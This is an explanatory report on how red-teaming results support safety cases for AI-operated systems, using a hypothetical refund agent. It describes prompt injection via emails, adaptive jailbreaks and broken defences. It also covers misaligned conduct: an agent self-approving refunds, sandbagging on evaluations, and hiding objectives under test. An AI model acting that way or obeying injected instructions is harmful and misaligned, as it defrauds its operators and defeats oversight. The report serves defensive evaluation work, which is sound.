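# Adversarial testing evidence in safety claims for AI-operated systems

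## Safety claims, safeguards and adversarial tests

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system's safeguards fail. Companies that build or run AI-operated systems use the results as evidence that those systems are safe. An AI-operated system is an AI model that answers requests or takes actions, together with the software and people around it. Examples include a chatbot with its content filters and a customer-service agent that passes hard cases to staff. A safety claim states that a specific system, in a specific setting, will not cause a specific harm more often than a stated limit. "Our assistant is safe" does not meet this definition because it doesn't specify a setting, harm or limit.

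Engineers were defending claims of this kind long before anyone made them about AI, and the format they settled on is the safety case.

### The safety case

A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular way. ONR's *Safety cases* (2026), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, separates claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that someone can verify, for example that reactor fuel will remain an intact barrier to the release of fission products during normal operation and the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence consists of facts from calculations, tests and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. Without it, a reader given a folder of good test results cannot tell whether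 the tests covered the faults that matter.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth component, the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. It also says that a safety case must be about outcomes. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" describes a process and could be true of a dangerous system. Whoever makes the safety claim bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The paper's example threshold is a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

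According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. At the same time, regulators moved from writing rules to setting goals, and each operator had to show how its own plant met them. The reasoning was that operators know their systems best and that detailed rules go out of date in a fast-changing industry. British railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, and the offshore oil and gas industry did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988.

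The Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56 defines a safety case in terms that writers on the subject still quote. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, takes its definition from the defence standard, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, also requires a safety case, according to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022). On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. In a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with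 a pass mark. Critics of the method include Haddon-Cave (2017), who complained of "paper safety" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the surge of interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, from 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a research programme on them. Adversarial testing was part of the idea early on. AISI pointed out at the time that one level of Google DeepMind's framework called for a "safety case with red team validation". AISI's *Safety Cases* lists the institute's output by date, from a template on cyber capabilities in December 2024 to a worked example on safeguards against misuse in June 2025.

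Google DeepMind has also written a safety case for a real model, arguing that the model lacks the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developer's intentions. The company cited the safety case in the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not establish something as basic as whether the document had informed the decision to release the model or was a piece of research.

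Safety cases may not transfer cleanly to AI systems. A traditional safety case assumes that engineers built the system to a specification and that the same input produces the same output. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, that its behaviour varies with the wording of a prompt, and that a supplier may update the model outside the control of the company that relies on it. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write the safety case at the end, to justify a finished system, whereas in aerospace a plane is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. Test flights without a crash would not be accepted as the whole argument for a plane's safety, which is a reason for caution about relying heavily on red-team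 results.

### A running example: the refund agent

A hypothetical online retailer uses an AI agent to handle complaints. It runs on a model that the retailer rents from an AI developer. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up the order, decides whether the customer is due a refund, and sends a request to the payment software. Refunds of up to 200 pounds go out without review, but a member of staff has to approve larger ones.

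The retailer's safety claim is that no email can make the agent pay more than 200 pounds without staff approval. The system is the agent with its payment software, the setting is the customer inbox, and the harm is an unapproved refund above 200 pounds. The limit is zero such refunds, because "no email" allows no exceptions, and a limit of zero is very hard to establish by testing.

Three safeguards support the claim:

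- Training has taught the model to ignore instructions in emails and to treat the text only as information about a complaint.
- A filter scans incoming text and holds back emails that look like attempts to direct the agent.
- The payment software has a fixed limit, and rejects any refund above 200 pounds that arrives without staff approval.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, calls this kind of layering "defence in depth", which means using several independent safeguards so that the others still hold if one fails. The training and the filter may not be independent, because both work by judging text and a single unusual wording might get past both. The payment limit instead compares a number with 200, in code that an engineer can read. It is also the kind of early design decision that Feakins and colleagues want to see more of. However, the software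 must let larger refunds through once staff have approved them, so the limit is only as strong as the check that an approval is genuine.

The retailer will have to build most of this argument alone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a comparable situation, in which a fictional robotics company wants to use a general-purpose AI agent to write product code. It concludes that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, as a component to build on, and that frontier developers do not currently provide one. Lee and colleagues' point about suppliers' updates also applies, since the model answering the retailer's email in June may not be the one it tested in March.

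### The terms, with examples

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful output or action. Safeguards include human checks as well as software. The filter is a safeguard, and so is the step where a member of the retailer's staff reads a request for 350 pounds and decides whether to approve it.

To red-team the refund agent, the retailer might hire two security testers, give them a copy of the agent connected to dummy accounts, and ask them to spend a week trying to make it issue an unapproved payment of 201 pounds.

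An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the safeguards respond and changes the attack accordingly. For example, a tester whose email is blocked by a filter might use what she learned to write a different one. A program that sends the same thousand stored attack emails to every system, regardless of how the system responds, is not adaptive.

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting a system to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The familiar case is a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a weapon, then explains it when the user rephrases the request. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties jailbreaking to prompts that produce harmful content. The idea has to be wider for a system that takes actions, because an unapproved refund of 900 pounds is a bypass even if everything the agent wrote was polite and harmless.

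In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, in order to redirect it. For example, a customer might email a complaint that includes, further down, a line telling the retailer's AI agent to refund 900 pounds. The attack succeeds if the agent treats that line as an order from the retailer. This is hard to prevent because the retailer's instructions and the customer's words both reach the model as text, and the model has to have learned which of them carries authority.

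### Why an opponent changes the test

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability and robustness separately. A reliable system consistently does its job under the conditions its designers had in mind, while a robust one behaves safely across a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attempts to make it cause harm. The retailer could measure reliability by running the agent on 10,000 past emails and counting the mistakes. That would be a sensible test, but it would provide very little evidence about the claim.

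Suppose, for example, that one ordinary email in 100,000 contains wording that makes the agent overpay. At 500 emails a day, such an email arrives about once every 200 days, and a test on 10,000 past emails would probably miss it. But someone who searches for the wording and finds it can send it every morning. The agent still performs as well as before on ordinary mail, but it fails every time this person sends that wording. A reliability test measures how often bad inputs come up by chance, so it doesn't show how often the agent will fail when an opponent chooses the inputs.

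Attackers can also try repeatedly. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 7% per attempt would produce that figure, and 7% might look tolerable to someone who had tested each attack once. Adaptive attackers can do better than independent attempts because they can learn from refusals. Defences have improved, and the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection were declining over time. But a lower success rate per attempt offers less protection when an attacker has time to make many attempts.

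*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of resistance to jailbreaks, first measures each system's safety on unmodified safety prompts, then checks whether that level holds under attack. It treats baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties. A system with a weak baseline may show a smaller drop under attack, presumably because its score had less room to fall. A system may even score better under attack than without it, if its developer trained it to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse any request in that form, including harmless ones. Such training helps somewhat against familiar attacks but gives little reason for confidence against unfamiliar ones.

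The claim about refunds therefore needs an adversarial test, and the quality of the adversary is part of the evidence. AISI argues more generally that a red team's failure to break a safeguard supports a safety case only if there are positive grounds for thinking the team was capable and had good reason to try hard.

### Where the pressure comes from

A safeguard's opponent can be a user who misuses the system, an outsider who plants text for the system to read, or the AI model itself.

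In misuse, the person giving the system its task wants the harmful result. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for help with a weapon or, in a milder case, falsely claim that a kettle is broken to get a refund. Because the user is the attacker, the operator can respond to that person by asking for proof or closing the account.

Planted text differs because the user may be innocent. For example, a customer might unknowingly forward a message in which a marketplace seller has put instructions to the agent. Closing the customer's account would achieve nothing. In the refund example the two sources overlap, since a customer's email is both a request and material that the agent reads, and a dishonest customer can write the hidden instructions personally. The retailer's wording handles this fairly well, because "no email" covers both cases.

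It does not cover misalignment in the model itself, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Suppose the agent, after training that rewarded it for closing complaints quickly, starts to mark refunds of 350 pounds as approved when nobody has approved them, even though every email it received was honest. The filter then has nothing to catch, and the training against instructions in emails does not help. Only the payment limit can stop the refunds, and only if the agent has no way to write the approval itself. When AISI set out its programme in 2024, it reported wide disagreement among researchers about how likely such behaviour is in more capable models.

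The model is also hard to test as an adversary because it may not try its hardest. A hired tester who wants the 201 pounds will try as hard in the trial as a real thief would, but a model may engage in sandbagging, which the same glossary defines as performing below its capabilities on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny.

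## Why a description of safeguards does not show that they work

The retailer could describe its refund agent's safeguards as training to resist instructions in emails, a filter on incoming text, and a payment limit of 200 pounds. This description could be accurate even if the filter missed most attacks, because "a filter scans incoming emails" is true however many attacks the filter catches.

### Seven grades of evidence

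The table lists types of evidence about a safeguard in order of the effort needed to produce them, from least to most.

| Grade | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Someone has chosen a measure against a particular harm | Whether anyone built it |
| Described | Other people can examine and criticise the design | Whether the live system matches the description |
| Installed | The safeguard is present and switched on | Whether it stops anything |
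| Works in ordinary use | It handles normal traffic without blocking too much | What happens when an opponent picks the input |
| Withstands known attacks | It stops attacks that people have already collected | What a new attack would do |
| Withstands adaptive attackers | Capable people studied it, tried to get past it and failed | Attackers with more time, skill or access, and later changes to the system |
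| Holds up in operation | It has kept working on real traffic | Whether anyone capable tried, and whether anyone would have noticed a failure |

A system can reach a later grade of evidence without meeting the earlier ones. For example, a year of operation with no unapproved refunds is weak evidence that the safeguards work if no thief knew that an AI agent was reading the emails.

The refund agent's three safeguards belong in different rows. For the model's training, the retailer has the developer's description and its own observation that the agent handles past emails sensibly. This evidence supports "works in ordinary use" but leaves some doubt about "installed", because the retailer rents the model and cannot see which model answers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that can check this by producing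 a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. The overhead was about 72 times per GPU compared with serving the same model normally, so nobody is likely to answer refund emails this way soon.

Suppose the filter's supplier ran it on a thousand stored attack emails and it caught 990. That result supports the claim that the filter "withstands known attacks", but it doesn't show whether the filter would stop a tester who reads the ten that got through and uses them to write a new attack.

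The payment limit is installed, and an engineer can read it. Testers would gain nothing by attacking the comparison with clever wording, since the wording of an email can't change the fact that 900 is more than 200. But a forged approval might pass the check that approvals are genuine. Until someone tries to forge one, that part of the safeguard is only "described".

### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, is an earlier example of engineers describing safeguards without showing that they worked. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, most likely because fuel had reached a hot air duct, and all 14 people on board died.

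Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and his later complaint about "paper safety" came out of that work. His Nimrod Review of 2009 concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its part of the work. The people involved largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over thirty years. In terms of the table, they had a description and a long record of ordinary use, and they relied on the record despite the gaps in the description.

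The Nimrod's safety case did not have to account for an adversary. The hazard was a fixed duct that leaking fuel could reach, and anyone with the right expertise could have seen the problem by inspecting the aircraft. A safeguard against people who are searching for gaps should require more evidence than the Nimrod's safety case did.

### Scores under attack

How much does a good record in ordinary use say about behaviour under attack? MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared benchmarks for AI, has tested this directly. From the paired scores of its jailbreak benchmark it calculates what it calls the resilience gap:

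resilience gap = safety score without attacks − safety score under attack

None of the 39 models tested scored as well under attack as in its safety rating. The count shows that the gap is general but not how large it is, since a model that lost one point counts the same as one that lost forty. A buyer would want to know the size of the gap for the particular model they are considering.

A benchmark's attacks are also fixed in advance, so it tests only against known attacks. An adaptive attacker can start with the same attacks and develop new ones, so the gap for that attacker is at least as large as the one the benchmark measures. Jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented", according to MLCommons, which follows wording from a forthcoming update to the international standard ISO/IEC 22989. This makes a retailer's claim that begins with "no email" hard to defend, at least if the claim rests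 on the model and the filter.

### The record of failed defences

For about a decade, researchers have published defences for machine-learning systems and other researchers have broken them. This began with adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Variants of simple, well-known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. The same thing happened to defences against poisoned training data, methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and several other kinds of defence.

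*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence's design. For most of the 12, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) was above 90%. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

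Two of the 12 defences are closely relevant to the refund agent because they try to keep a model focused on the user's task when it reads outside text. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's stored attacks, but above 95% for both defences with an automated search that adapted to the defence. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one of the two defences and 178 on the other. A developer could therefore truthfully report an attack success rate of 1% or above 95% for the same defence, depending on who attacked it.

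The original researchers may have been careful and still made this mistake. Stored attacks worked on some earlier model, and a developer who tunes a defence until they all fail has learned only how to stop that set. For defences that rely on added instructions, Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and without it.

The paper has limits that matter for a safety claim. Its attackers had large computing budgets because the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A defence that takes a day on a cluster of machines to break might be enough to protect a 900-pound refund, unless the thief can reuse the attack. The team also attacked each defence separately, so the results don't establish how well several layers would work together.

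The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update reports falling success rates for prompt injection, which is somewhat more encouraging for defenders, but testing practice has been slower to change. In February 2026, MLCommons said the field still often relied on informal collections of attacks, and that organisations tested against different sets and struggled to justify their coverage to an auditor.

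### What reviewers can learn from documents

Most outside assessments of AI companies rest on what the companies publish. The most detailed, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation and a reason. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with practices already in use.

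A review like this is good at finding what is missing, and it can do so without access to a model. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could also compare versions of a framework to see where a company had weakened a commitment without explaining why.

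The scores measure whether a commitment is present, not its quality. The paper lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that companies do not do what they have written. A company could promise excellent red teaming and do it badly, or do it well and describe it only vaguely. Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that its safeguards stop about a third of attacks, or even that they are stronger than Cohere's.

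Letter grades have the same problem and are easier to misread. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports on the July edition of the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing marks. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. That finding is serious, but it is about commitments and provides almost no evidence about whether a particular filter works.

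Reviewers also depend on how much companies choose to disclose, and many are disclosing less. Stanford University (2025) reported that scores on its company transparency index had generally fallen. Among the six companies it had scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Meta had published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model. A company that discloses less gets a lower grade whether or not its safeguards have changed.

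A document that reports real tests may still omit what a reader needs to judge them. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined what 21 sets of rules and guidance, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, ask evaluation reports to contain. Only 8 asked for information bearing on the integrity of the process. Only 2 asked for the auditors' resources and access. Without those details, a report that "the red team found no bypass" could describe two people working for an afternoon or fifty working for a month.

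### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that even a well-run adversarial test is not enough to support some claims, because those claims are about something inside the model and the test measures only its outputs.

They rank an auditor's access on five levels, from lowest to highest: the model's behaviour, documentation, partial access to its internals, full access to its internals, and "state-embedded" access. For each law or policy, they compare the level its accepted evidence assumes (A) with the level independent auditors can routinely get (V). Where V is lower than A, they call the difference the audit gap. They coded 21 instruments and discuss seven closely. All seven had a gap for at least one claim. Singapore's AI Verify came closest to having none, because many of its claims concern things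 a tester can observe. California's SB-53 was among the worst, because it covers catastrophic capability and auditors do not get the access they would need to check it.

The core of the argument is about claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden objective". A model that hides an objective whenever it is under test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Bayes' rule makes the consequence plain:

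odds of a hidden objective after the test = odds before × P(record | hidden objective) / P(record | no hidden objective)

If the two models are equally likely to produce the same record, the fraction equals one and the odds do not change, however many tests are run. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim fragile when the evidence does not shift the odds in its favor, or when no independent party can reproduce the check, though the claim may still be true.

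That argument is correct for a model that conceals perfectly, but real models may not. Suppose a model reveals what it is hiding in one test out of ten, and the tests are independent. The chance that it gets through 50 of them cleanly is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%, so a clean record would be strong evidence. A clean record is weaker evidence for models that can tell when they are being tested, because they may slip rarely or only after deployment.

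To narrow the gap, the paper proposes adding evidence from inside the model. One method is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether a response is deceptive. In one study that the paper cites, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers had access to the model's internals, which outside auditors usually do not. The paper also addresses the objection that this could replace one kind of fragile evidence with another, since a probe can predict correctly without detecting the property it is meant to detect. It proposes requiring several methods to agree, and narrowing the claims that governments ask for if the methods prove unreliable.

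Seth and Sankarapu's survey of laws is weaker than their argument. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text, and they acknowledge that deciding what access auditors "should" have involves judgement.

They also accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for bounded claims about what a system does. Most of the retailer's claim is bounded in this way, because an unapproved refund of 900 pounds shows up in the accounts. The exception is the possibility that the model starts writing its own approvals. Trying to prove that the model has no such tendency would run into the audit gap, so the retailer does better to deny the agent any means of writing approvals.

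### What documentation is good for

The one-page description is still useful because an adaptive test depends on it. Computer security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows how the system works, and Nasr and colleagues include that assumption in their definition of a strong attacker. If testers know that there is a filter, a trained model and an approval check, they can divide their week among all three. Otherwise, they may spend the whole week on the filter and never reach the approval check, and the retailer would then have a clean result that covers only the filter.

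A description of the payment software also helps engineers predict how it will handle cases that nobody tested. If the software compares the amount with 200, an engineer who has seen it reject 201 and 900 can be confident that it will reject 350. The filter, however, may catch two emails and miss a third that a human reader would call nearly identical. Without some account of how the filter decides, the test results show little about other emails.

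The retailer also needs documents to repeat the tests, because when the developer updates the model, it will want to run the same attacks again and compare the results. MLCommons recommends keeping the code that generates each attack, along with its settings, and running every attack alongside a baseline without it. It also recommends checking the automated judge separately for each family of attacks, because a judge can be accurate on average and still always get one family wrong.

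### Proof as an alternative to testing

Engineers can evaluate some safeguards without having to ask how skilled the attacker was. They can use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. This used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this has changed. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

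The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The team turned the expected outcome of each test into a mathematical statement, Claude wrote a proof, and a proof checker called Rocq verified it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 megabytes, whereas fuzz tests only sample those inputs. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also fixed some bugs.

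The payment limit is a natural candidate for proof. The proof would have to show that the software never makes a payment above 200 pounds without valid approval. It would cover every possible email, because it does not depend on what emails contain, and it would hold even if the model acted against the retailer's interests.

The gaps in a proof depend first on the statement being proved. Suppose a retailer proves that its AI system cannot issue a refund above 200 pounds without valid approval. The system could still issue five refunds of 200 pounds each without approval, and the retailer would lose 1,000 pounds. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Here, "valid approval" assumes that staff check each request. If they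 approve whatever appears on the screen, the theorem remains true but the system can still pay refunds it shouldn't.

A proof also covers only a model of the machine. The Anthropic proofs assume a single-threaded program on one type of processor, with a fixed memory budget and a simplified version of Linux, and they do not establish that the libraries have no other bugs. The software beneath a verified program can also have bugs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzz-tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language that had checked the proof.

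An announcement can also overstate what a proof covers. The Ethereum Foundation examined a post about the verification of SP1, a system that runs programs and proves that it ran them properly. The post used the word "correctness", but the engineers had proved only the soundness of certain instructions, and they relied on unproved assumptions about the parts that connect them. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. This is one side's account, and the two firms are in a bitter dispute about it. Anthropic was more careful with FlashProve. According to Help Net Security, the team would not promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code all match, and left that for people to check by hand.

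So a retailer that buys "formally verified" payment software should ask to see the statement that was proved and the assumptions behind it, and have someone attack those assumptions. The training and the filter cannot yet be formally verified, because a proof would need an exact definition of which emails count as an attempt to direct the agent, and nobody can write one yet.

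## Stating the claim and the attacker before testing

The retailer's claim that no email can make the agent pay more than 200 pounds without staff approval is vague enough that the retailer can explain away some successful attacks. If a tester gets several smaller refunds on the same order, the retailer can reply that no single payment was above the limit. If another tester gets 900 pounds after a model update, the retailer can reply that the claim covered only the old model.

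To rule out such replies, a claim has to specify the system's version and configuration, the harm, the attacker, the setting, the period it covers, and the failure rate its author will tolerate. Configuration matters because a developer may offer one model with different safeguards to different customers, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue for testing the whole product, since a model that is safe alone can become dangerous once a company connects it to payment software.

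The tolerated rate is awkward to write down because "at most one time in ten" sounds worse than "no email", but testing can support that limit.

### The UK AI Security Institute's five principles

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has turned this advice into a five-step procedure for developers, set out in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) and the post that introduced it, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies all five steps to an imaginary AI assistant.

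The developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. AISI suggests rewriting existing policies as requirements. For example, a usage policy might forbid users to carry out cyber attacks with the model, and the requirement would be that safeguards must prevent them from doing so. A successful attack violates the policy, but it shows that the requirement has not been met. The developer should also write down which attackers the requirement covers and what it assumes. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the assistant must not add more than a threshold amount of expected harm, and the attacker is a novice with less than 30,000 dollars who spends over two weeks on the attempt. Without these details, the developer can't tell whether a professional's bypass counts as a failure to meet the requirement.

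The next step is to write a plan that lists the safeguards. AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which stop someone with access from getting harmful behaviour from the system, from access safeguards, which keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time. The refund agent's training, filter and payment limit are all system safeguards, so writing the plan shows the retailer before testing that it has none of the other two kinds. Without a plan, the testers may also attack something other than the live system. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so a test on a frozen copy would measure a different system from the one people use.

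The third step is to document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red teaming, runs on stored datasets, and automated attacks. AISI wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess it. For each item, the developer should record whether it concerns one safeguard or the whole system. Wang and colleagues recommend testing both ways, because a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. If the retailer skips this record, a good score for the filter can be used as evidence for the whole agent.

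Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks appear after release. Without a plan, the developer will keep making a claim about a system that has since changed. The plan should say what triggers a new test and how soon a repair must follow. Clymer and colleagues allow one month. They simulated the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak, which they define as an automatic way to get the answers that unrestricted access would give. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. One month is soon enough there because their attacker needs weeks of help from the assistant. The refund thief needs only one email, so a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

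Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are enough, and writes a justification that outsiders can criticise. Without this step, no argument connects the evidence to the claim. AISI also sees value in publishing a version of the justification with sensitive details removed. The developer should set the standard for what counts as enough at the start.

### What goes into a threat model

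A threat model specifies who might attack, with what resources, and to what end. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the threat model, the scoring rule and the testing procedure as well as on the AI model itself.

A description of the attacker starts with their skill and their knowledge of the safeguards, since both help an attacker adapt to a defence, as Nasr and colleagues did. Clymer and colleagues ask for testers who are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for and who know at least as much about the safeguards, so that any error overstates the risk.

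Changing only the attacker's access can change whether a safety claim holds. Wang and colleagues note that attackers who have a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can usually retrain it enough to break its safeguards. A claim about refusal training may therefore hold while a provider hosts the model but fail if attackers can download it. For the refund agent, the important distinction is between a customer who can only send emails and an employee who can log in to the approval software.

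The number of accounts is easy to overlook. Suppose the retailer closes an account after three suspicious emails, each email has a 2% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.98^(3 × number of accounts)

A thief with one account succeeds about 6% of the time, a thief with five accounts 26%, and a thief with fifty accounts 95%. If the retailer tolerates theft succeeding in one campaign out of ten, the agent passes against the first thief and fails against the other two.

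Time and money work in a similar way. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the strength of safeguards by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. A safeguard that costs 5,000 dollars to break would stop someone with 500 dollars but not Clymer and colleagues' novice. Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. This is more useful than "none found" because readers can compare it with an attacker's budget.

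The last entry is how much the attacker minds being caught. A customer using her own name may give up after one blocked email, while a thief with stolen identities will carry on. Clymer and colleagues account for this by counting each ban as lost time. Testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have lost them, and the developer adds the time needed to replace an account to their recorded hours. A separate team measures that time, and experts estimate how long it would take by illegal routes that testers cannot try.

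Assuming the strongest possible attacker can make a test unrealistic or overly cautious, even though a claim that survives such an attacker should also survive weaker ones. Wang and colleagues object that attacks with unlimited, undisguised queries are unrealistic where the operator can ban users, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf". For example, a retailer that tests its refund process against a state intelligence service will fail every test and learn little about ordinary thieves.

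### Deciding what counts as a failure

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large jailbreak study. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests in the political category, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. It is therefore unclear what the original study measured when it reported a success rate above 80% in that category on two OpenAI models.

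How successes are counted can affect a score more than which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method was credited with a success if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the second got only one response per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the scores do not show which method is better.

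Whoever makes a claim should therefore fix the unit of counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's Claude 2 report, which flagged 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report omitted the number of harmful responses. That is the figure users would care about, since they receive responses. When a person attacks adaptively, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt builds on the previous one.

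Some results fall between success and failure. Clymer and colleagues score each response from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For the refund agent, a scale that records how far an attack gets works better. An email may get past the filter and the agent may then request 900 pounds, but the payment software may reject the request. In that case two of the three safeguards have failed, although no money has been paid out.

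The scorer makes mistakes too. If it recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of harmless outcomes as successes, then:

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In Chouldechova and colleagues' illustration, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The retailer's main outcome can be checked against its bank account without such a judge, which is a great advantage of a claim about money.

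The scoring rule also needs a limit on how many harmless requests are wrongly blocked, because a filter that holds back every email would pass any attack test. GovAI wants developers to report false-positive rates on benign prompts alongside robustness. At 500 emails a day, wrongly blocking even 1% would inconvenience about five customers.

### Recording the criteria before the results

Suppose thieves would succeed in one campaign out of five, and the retailer runs campaigns in batches of five until a batch is clean. Each batch has a 33% chance of being clean, so within three batches the retailer has a 70% chance of getting a clean result it can truthfully show its insurer. Wang and colleagues describe the opposite distortion, in which a team that finds one jailbreak and stops can report a 100% failure rate, while a team that also makes 99 failed attempts reports 1% for the same weakness.

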